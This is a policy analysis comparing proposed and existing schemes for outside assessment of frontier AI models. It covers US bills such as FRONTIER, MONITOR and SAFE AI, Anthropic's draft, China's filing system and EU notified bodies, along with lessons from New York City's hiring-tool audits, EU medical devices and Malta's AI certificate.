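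A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to recommend too much rather than too little.

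The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers would get no such protection, which reverses the arrangement in SB 813.

The verifier reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot quietly discard a bad report. Each report must describe any limits on the verifier's access. The developer does not need the verifier's approval to release a model, but if the verifier decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model.

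Rep. Lori Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares it with two other bills. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that text named laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

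### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the Energy Department's tests

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Private verifiers would assess the models, as under FRONTIER, but a developer would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could impose them on every developer (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

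The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

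The draft would regulate AI development more closely than its rivals would. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office. The proposal's main weakness is that, while the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most other measures would start only after 18 months. A company that replaced its best model every three months, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would go through six versions in that time.

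An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the simplest one-agency design. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A set of principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also favoured a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October.

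### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit them to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

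Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the bill would let evaluators certify their own fitness without a licence. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

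Hashim considers the draft much weaker than FRONTIER, though he thinks it is stronger on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

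Self-certification is the weakest feature of Anthropic's draft, because a poor evaluator would lose work only if its clients wanted a stricter one. Under FRONTIER, a poor verifier can at least lose its licence.

### China's filing system and the EU's AI Office

Since 2023, China has required companies to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company sends a report assessing the service's training data and answers to the provincial office, where officials test the service with their own questions before passing the file to the national office.

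Filing works much like licensing, because companies wait for the authorities to accept the file before they launch. The national office had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that only builds an app on an accepted model goes through a simpler local registration. The national office screens for political dissent as well as dangerous content.

The EU's Digital Omnibus gives a central body a small assessment role by making the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they are sold. In the Commission's original proposal, this applied where a system already needed outside assessment and its provider had also made the general-purpose model inside it. For example, a model developer that built its own face-identification software could have to go to the Commission. The proposal let the Commission delegate the work to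 notified bodies acting on its behalf, with the provider paying, but the Commission would still make the decision even if private engineers did all the testing.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who sets the criterion | Who tests | Who decides on release | Effect of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's agency | Agency | Developer, with agency review | Developer | Reduced liability |
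| Tutt's "FDA" | Agency | Agency, reviewing evidence as for drugs | Agency, for the most dangerous algorithms | Permission |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set the rules | Licensed private regulators | Private regulator, under its rules | Fulfils a legal duty |
| SB 813, early version | Private organisations, in plans the attorney general accepts | The same organisations | Developer | Reduced liability |
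| FRONTIER, July text | Congress and Commerce; verifiers choose methods | Licensed verifiers | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Fulfils a legal duty |
| MONITOR | Commerce regulator | Private verifiers | Government | Permission |
| SAFE AI | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Shows that the model meets compulsory standards |
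| Anthropic's draft | No official standard | Self-certified evaluators | Developer, unless a court intervenes | Fulfils a legal duty |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Energy Department | Developer, but only after the tests | Condition of release |
| EU, self-assessment to harmonised standards | Legislators and standards bodies | Provider | Provider | Presumption of conformity |
| EU, notified body | Legislators and standards bodies | Notified body | Notified body, by granting or refusing the certificate | Condition of sale |
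| EU, Commission assessment | Legislators and standards bodies | Commission, or notified bodies for it | Commission | Condition of sale |
| China's filing system | Government and its standards committee | Company or outside body, then officials | Cyberspace Administration | Permission in practice |

American legislators disagree most about the third column. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use the same kind of private verifier, but if the government took no action, a model could go on sale under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR.

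### Arguments for and against one agency

Expertise is scarce, which favours collecting it in one place. Splitting the few hundred full-time specialists among competing firms could leave each firm without someone who understands, for example, biological weapons or deception by models. Governments also hold classified knowledge about nuclear weapons that private testers usually cannot use. However, a public agency may struggle to match private salaries, and competing firms can specialise. FRONTIER lets a verifier subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

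Supporters of private verification say it can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that a competitive market will work where perfect but fixed rules will not. But the market for frontier assessment hardly exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint, points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessors built from scratch.

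The institute also warns that a requirement that depends on CAISI is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If five laboratories each release a model every three months, 20 models a year will need assessment. At the pace of METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, an agency with three teams would finish about 14 assessments a year, and its backlog would grow by six a year. Private verifiers would face the same workload, so they would help only if they could hire faster than the government.

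With several assessors, standards can diverge. Suppose five verifiers would each wrongly pass a certain dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A developer who could try all five would have a 41 per cent chance of getting the model passed by at least one. FRONTIER makes this harder by sending every report straight to the government, though a developer could still move to a more lenient verifier later. A single agency would apply the same test to every developer, but any flaw in that test would affect every assessment, whereas a second verifier with different methods might notice what the first had missed.

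Either kind of assessor can become too close to the industry. Private verifiers depend on developers for fees, which creates the risks that the Gujarat experiment exposed. An agency with its own budget avoids that pressure, but it still depends on a few companies for information, and its staff may hope to work for them. FRONTIER would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are, but it provides no similar check on the Under Secretary.

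Developers worry that more assessors mean more leaks. If each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of five assessors leaks is 4.9 per cent, against 1 per cent for a single agency. But if each assessor serves one developer, a leak exposes one company's secrets, while a leak from the agency exposes all five. The expected number of exposed companies is the same either way, one every 20 years. An agency is better if any leak would be a disaster, and separate assessors are better if the main concern is all five companies' secrets leaking at once. A government that holds every company's model weights may also be tempted to use them for its own purposes.

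For the biggest developers, cost is a weak objection to either design. A company in FRONTIER's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Six assessments in those three years, at the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues suggest as a minimum for moderate assurance, would come to 0.06 per cent of that $10 billion. A single agency would avoid duplicating the secure offices and test equipment that several assessors would each need. A delay of a few weeks could easily cost a developer more than the assessment, in which case the speed of the decision matters more than the fee.

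The most serious objection to a powerful agency is the risk of political control, since an official who can block a dangerous model can also block one whose developer has angered the president. Hashim attributes the court procedure in Anthropic's draft to the company's experience of a capricious executive branch. Private testing only partly protects against this risk. In the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers, and can suspend a model without the Under Secretary's agreement.

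That text is meant to limit the power rather than remove it. Orders must give reasons and they expire, Congress receives copies, and courts can review final orders. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The safeguards would help an unfairly treated company win eventually, though it might lose weeks of sales first. They would not help if the Secretary ignored a real danger, because a verifier can refer the matter but cannot compel action.

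### Medical devices approved first in Europe or America

Medical devices offer one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches. In the United States, the FDA approves high-risk devices, while in the EU, manufacturers choose among private notified bodies. To compare the results of the two systems, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (BMJ, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010 and counted later safety alerts and recalls.

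| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that those approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 6.2) but lies entirely above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

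The difference may not be due to who assessed the devices. American law required makers of high-risk devices to show that they were effective, while European law required only evidence that they were safe and performed as intended, which was easier to provide. An FDA that applied the European criterion might have approved many of the same devices. The two systems differed in both the criterion and the assessor, two of the four choices, so the study cannot separate their effects.

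Manufacturers also chose where to apply first. Those with weak evidence had good reason to start in Europe, and their devices might have had more safety problems under any regulator. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 103 had no American approval, which could mean that the FDA would have rejected them or that their makers never applied. Recalls and alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careful authority finds more faults. The study did not count patients who benefited from getting a good device sooner, and earlier access was the main benefit of the European system.

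The result is still a reason not to assume that private assessors will be as strict as a public agency by default. It supports choosing FRONTIER's licensing rules over self-certification more clearly than it supports choosing a public agency over licensed verifiers. The EU has since tightened its device law, so the figures don't reflect the current system.

### A disagreement on the eve of release

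Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on Tuesday. On Monday an outside verifier finds that, with the safety filters off, the model broke into a realistic copy of a power company's network in 2 of 40 attempts. The developer accepts the result but says its filters stopped all 300 of its own attempts to misuse the model this way. The verifier replies that a filter that fails 1 per cent of the time could still stop 300 attempts in a row, and that a determined attacker would keep trying.

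Both are right about their own evidence. The two successes prove the model has the ability, and nobody has enough trials to show that the filters will hold. They agree on nearly all the facts, so the outcome depends on which of them bears the burden of proof.

Under MONITOR, the developer cannot release the model on Tuesday unless it persuades the government to approve it, however weak the verifier's case may be. Officials would have the verifier's findings and the developer's reply to work from. If they lacked the expertise to choose between them, they could wait, with little consequence for themselves. This is the safest of the four designs if the verifier is right, but if the verifier is wrong, the public goes without a useful model while officials hesitate, and companies have to wait to use it to find security flaws in their own networks.

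SAFE AI would replace the private verifier with a government evaluator who works inside the company. The disagreement would probably start earlier, because the evaluator tests the model before staff use it internally. If the fault still emerged on Monday, the evaluator could repeat the developer's filter tests on the company's own systems instead of arguing about a written summary. The Commerce Secretary would then decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. The government would be judging the work of its own employees, so a developer that thought the evaluator was incompetent would have no independent assessor on its side.

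Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer may release the model on Tuesday unless the Secretary acts first. The verifier has to refer the matter to the Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must then do so as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. A verifier that took the full 72 hours would report on Thursday. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a natural reading, the risk must be near, even if the disaster is not, so a model that anyone could misuse from Tuesday might qualify.

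The Secretary could then issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip that step if there is no time. The case would continue as follows:

- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
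- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- A federal court in Washington can review the final order but can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can suspend the provisional order.
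- Each day of disobedience can cost up to $10 million, and wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

The process is slower if the verifier considers the filters inadequate but the danger not imminent. When the new finding overturns its last report, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report to the developer and the government. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to assess that response. The developer must send both the response and the assessment to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplementary report. The model could be on sale throughout these four weeks.

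Under Anthropic's draft, the model also goes on sale on Tuesday unless a court has stopped it. The Commerce Department would have to build a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI would weigh the 2 successes in 40 against the 300 clean trials. The judge would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. A developer whom the government had singled out for political reasons would get a hearing before losing any sales, which FRONTIER does not guarantee. But an attacker who found a way past the filters could exploit the model before the court ruled.

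## What happened when assessment schemes were put into practice

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills are not law, so nobody knows how their verifiers would perform. But New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, the EU has applied stricter rules to medical devices and their assessors since 2021, and Malta announced an official certificate for AI in 2019. Much of the trouble in these schemes was not caused by the tests.

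### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* gives 5 July 2023 as the starting date.

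Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates an impact ratio from selection rates. A selection rate is the share of a group that the tool advances to the next stage. The auditor calculates this rate for each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest one. Suppose 400 men and 600 women apply to a chain of shops, and the tool advances 160 of the men and 204 of the women. The rates are 40 and 34 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85.

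American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to have the ratio measured but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under other laws.

The measurement is also less reliable than it looks, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. If another 200 people had applied to the shops without stating their sex, the auditor would leave them out. But if they were all women, the women's ratio would really be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all, or 1.26 if it advanced them all. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Auditing the Audits* for the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Where the audits disclosed how many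 applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes the applicants with missing data all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Auditors may also pool results from different jobs and employers that use the same tool, so a tool that favours men for warehouse work and women for the tills could look even-handed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore argues that each position needs its own analysis. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women were 51.5 per cent of those registered at a public employment agency in Barcelona and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which is not a significant gap overall. But the ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 in mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in full-time ones.

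The rules allow auditors to use invented test data when there is too little historical data, and some auditors had no real applicants to study. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to produce the candidates' scores, so the results contained no information about the tool.

### Who decides whether the law applies

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

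The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where the students did not find it. An employer may also have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

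The law's definition makes the decision about whether a tool is covered easy to get wrong and hard to challenge. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two shops buy the same program, one that weights the program's score at 50 per cent and the interview at 30 needs an audit, while one that reverses those weights does not. A candidate sees no difference between the two shops. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company applies the definition to itself.

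An employer whose audit finds a low ratio also has a reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win more than that in a discrimination suit. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such withholding may be why only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so ratios for lower-paid work may differ. Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection, in which 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

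New York City did little to identify employers that had not published audits. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

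Those 32 companies had at least published something. An employer that kept quiet would have come to the department's attention only through a complaint, from a candidate who probably did not know that a program had screened the application. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that performs these audits.)

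Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an interest in automated decisions, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. More inspectors would catch more employers that misapply the definition, but they could not act against employers that actually give the interview more weight than the tool's output. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does rather than how the employer says it uses the output, and would put all audits in one public repository. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register the systems they consider exempt, which gives authorities a list to check.

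### Europe's medical device bottleneck

The scandal over PIP's breast implants helped persuade the EU to replace its medical device law. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more clinical evidence, and it requires more products, including much medical software, to be assessed by a notified body. This increased the notified bodies' work, but each of them also had to apply again for designation under stricter criteria, so none was approved under the new regulation at first.

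| End of year | Notified bodies designated | Certificates issued under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | – |
| 2021 | 25 | – |
| 2022 | 36 | 2,780 |
| 2023 | 42 | About 5,700 |
| 2024 | 50 | 11,292 |
| 2025 | 53 (early 2026) | 17,260 |

The counts of notified bodies up to 2024 come from *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. The latest count comes from a survey for the European Commission (2026). The certificate totals cover those issued by Team-NB's members and include certificates for diagnostic tests, which fall under a parallel regulation. For 2025, RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* gives a slightly lower total of 16,453 certificates.

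The number of designated bodies overstates the capacity for assessment. In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), the median body had issued 68 certificates, so the less active half must have issued less than a tenth of the total. A body with free staff may also lack the authority to assess a manufacturer's kind of product.

By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications to certify medical devices, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. If each application leads to one certificate, more than 15,000 applications were still pending or had been withdrawn. Most refusals did not concern dangerous products. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 39 per cent were for incomplete applications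 and 26 per cent were for products outside the notified body's designation.

Most certificates took more than a year. For a certificate covering both the product and the maker's quality system, 60 per cent of notified bodies needed 13 to 18 months after signing the contract, and 29 per cent needed 19 to 24. But the manufacturer had the file for 58 per cent of that time, while it answered questions or produced missing evidence. In an 18-month assessment, the notified body would have the file for about seven and a half months, so working twice as fast would save less than four months. A shortage of assessors therefore explains only part of the delay, and much of the rest arose because manufacturers did not yet know how to meet the new requirements.

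The EU responded by moving the deadlines:

- In April 2020, a month before the regulation was due to apply, legislators postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic.
- Certificates under the old law were to expire by May 2024. In March 2023 legislators extended them to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for others, provided that the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time.
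- Diagnostic tests received extensions in 2022 and again in 2024, some of them to the end of 2029.

The extensions kept useful devices in hospitals, but they also kept products on sale for years under rules that the EU had judged too weak after PIP. They also reduced the pressure on manufacturers to apply for certification. RAPS reports that the number of certificates grew more slowly in 2025 and that notified bodies cut staff because they had less work. The extensions are a plausible cause, though the complexity of the regulation may also have put manufacturers off. If the extensions were the cause, postponing a deadline to give assessors time to prepare can lead them to cut staff instead. The same could happen under the AI Act, whose notified bodies are still waiting for designation.

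### Malta's voluntary certificate

Malta set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2018, mainly to certify blockchain systems. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) announced an extension to AI, calling it the "world's first national AI certification programme". A developer seeking a certificate chooses an auditor from the authority's register. The auditor must follow ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, according to Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*. The authority then decides whether to issue the certificate.

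The authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, confirmed in an interview with Camilleri Clarke that the certificate was not mandatory and suggested that EU policy might change this (*Malta at the forefront of technology certification*). According to the Malta Employers' Association, the scheme excludes applications connected with activities that other authorities license, such as finance and gaming. Those are two of Malta's largest industries, so the authority had to look for customers elsewhere.

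It is unclear how many AI systems Malta has certified. The programme still formally exists, and OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) lists it, but the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) has shifted to other work. In MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025*, its chairperson writes that the authority originally focused on certification and now has a broader and more strategic role. The report's highlights include a national supercomputing facility. The authority also offers a "Technology Assurance Sandbox", in which developers work gradually towards recognised standards.

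This history suggests weak demand, but proving it would require a count of applications. The small home market and the exclusion of some industries would have limited the scheme even if buyers liked certificates. The certificate also brings little legal benefit because it does not replace the assessment under the AI Act. Companies do buy voluntary certificates when they solve a commercial problem. Fairly Trained certification helps music companies reassure customers about copyright, and AIUC-1 certification gives access to insurance.

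### What assessment costs a large and a small developer

Brundage and colleagues loosely guess that an audit with moderate assurance would cost a leading developer $1 million or more. This remains the best estimate, and such a company can easily afford it. Its staff's time could cost more than the fee. If 20 engineers who each cost $1 million a year spent a tenth of their time helping the auditors, that would add $2 million.

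Smaller companies face a different problem, because some costs do not shrink with the company. The European Commission expected verification to cost a few thousand euros, but a provider also needs a quality management system. In a study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year.

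Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to calculate that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Center is a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation.

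Three of the study's researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had treated their upper limits as typical. They argued that many companies already have a quality management system and do some of what the Act requires, and that most AI systems are not high-risk. This is a good answer to the €31 billion estimate, but it is less convincing for a start-up with one hiring tool, which typically has no quality system yet. The Act lets the smallest firms use a simplified system, which should bring their costs below Mueller's figure. All these estimates are forecasts made years before any provider had to comply.

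### How frontier models differ

In New York, Malta and the EU's medical device sector, governments designed a check and assumed that the right companies would come forward and competent assessors would be ready. Employers in New York could decide they did not need an audit. European manufacturers had to apply, but neither they nor the notified bodies were ready. Malta had a register of auditors but gave companies little reason to hire them.

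For frontier models, it is much easier to tell who must comply. Perhaps five companies train the most capable models, and a regulator would notice at once if one of them didn't report. A developer could still dispute whether a model it uses only internally counts, so the law has to state explicitly that it does.

Demand for assessment is also less of a problem than in Malta. Leading developers already let outsiders assess their systems, partly because governments and the public are watching them. But the developers set the terms of access, as Apollo Research found at OpenAI, and a developer that lost interest could withdraw access.

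Frontier models compare worst with medical devices on assessment capacity. Europe has more than 50 notified bodies for medical devices, and a typical certificate still takes over a year. If a developer released a new version every three months, a frontier model would be about five versions out of date by the end of a 15-month assessment. AI companies also compete to hire the few hundred specialists who could assess these models. If legislators required outside assessment and then postponed it, as the EU did with medical devices, some of those specialists would probably go to work for the developers.

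## Why bills requiring outside assessment have failed

The EU made outside assessment of AI compulsory, though it later postponed the rules. In North America, most bills that would have required outside assessment never became law, or became law only after legislators removed the requirement. People who follow these bills blame lobbying, missing standards and competition with China, among other things. Knowing how often bills fail in general helps in judging these explanations.

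### The base rate

Members of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, about 1.7 per cent, became law. Proposals become law somewhat more often than that, because Congress often copies the text of one bill into another.

If each bill has a 1.7 per cent chance of passing, five bills would all fail about 92 per cent of the time (0.983⁵). Suppose one theory is that Congress will never pass an outside-assessment requirement, and another is that such a requirement makes no difference to a bill's chances. Five failures are certain under the first theory and 92 per cent likely under the second. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should be 52 per cent confident in the first after five failures. The federal failures are therefore almost no evidence that requiring outside assessment causes bills to fail.

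The calculation counts all bills equally, although legislators introduce many of them only to make a point. We can learn a little more from the failure of a bill with powerful sponsors, or from a veto, since California's governor vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him in 2024. The most informative cases are the bills that passed without their assessment clause, because the same legislators accepted the rest of the bill.

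### Six attempts from 2022 to 2025

| Proposal | Assessment it contained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA, June 2022 | An audit, by an outsider if the minister chose, when the minister suspected a violation | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| US Senate bill S.3312, November 2023 | Companies certify themselves against government standards | Committee approved it in July 2024; no vote in the full Senate |
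| California's SB 1047, February 2024 | Annual independent audits from 2026 | Passed, then vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, March 2025 | Annual independent audits | Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill in June 2025; it became law that December |
| California's SB 53, audits added July 2025 | Annual independent audits from 2030 | Legislators removed the audits in early September 2025; it became law that month |
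| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department tests before release | No committee vote |

Even the weakest of these requirements failed. S.3312, from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, covered "critical-impact" AI, such as systems that run power grids or identify people by their faces. It would have let companies certify their own compliance, which ISO/IEC would call a declaration, though people often list it among the certification bills. The bill never reached the floor, even though Thune was then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate.

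Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of a larger bill that also rewrote privacy law. The act would have let the minister order an audit, at the company's expense, on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules, but it would not have required routine outside assessment. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session in January 2025, which killed all unfinished government bills. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the act would not return in the same form.

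SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Besides the audits, it required developers to be able to shut a model down, and it let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom gave several reasons for vetoing the bill but did not single out the audits. He objected that it covered models by size and cost, regardless of use, so it could impose strict rules on a large model's most basic functions while ignoring a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

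State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then wrote the narrower SB 53. A group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto spoke favourably of outside assessment in June 2025, and Wiener added an audit requirement the following month. It was removed by early September. New York's bill lost its audit requirement before the final votes in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated further cuts, including lowering the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

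Legislators seldom publish their reasons for deleting a clause, so any explanation of the deletions in both states is partly guesswork. The sponsors probably did not change their minds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, signed a letter to the US Senate in September 2026 demanding that AI audits be both mandatory and independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, which 20 organisations signed (ARI, 2026).

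### The Senate in September 2026

By autumn 2026 Thune was Senate majority leader, and he and Klobuchar were trying again, now with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe. It would also have let the government block certain unsafe models, allowed companies to challenge those decisions in court, and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

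The talks took place just after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their own products could threaten human existence, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then demanded a vote on their year-old testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But the election was near, and on 16 September Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before it had essentially gone. On 29 September they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

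That same day Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. The request failed because Cruz objected, and a single senator's objection is enough to block unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

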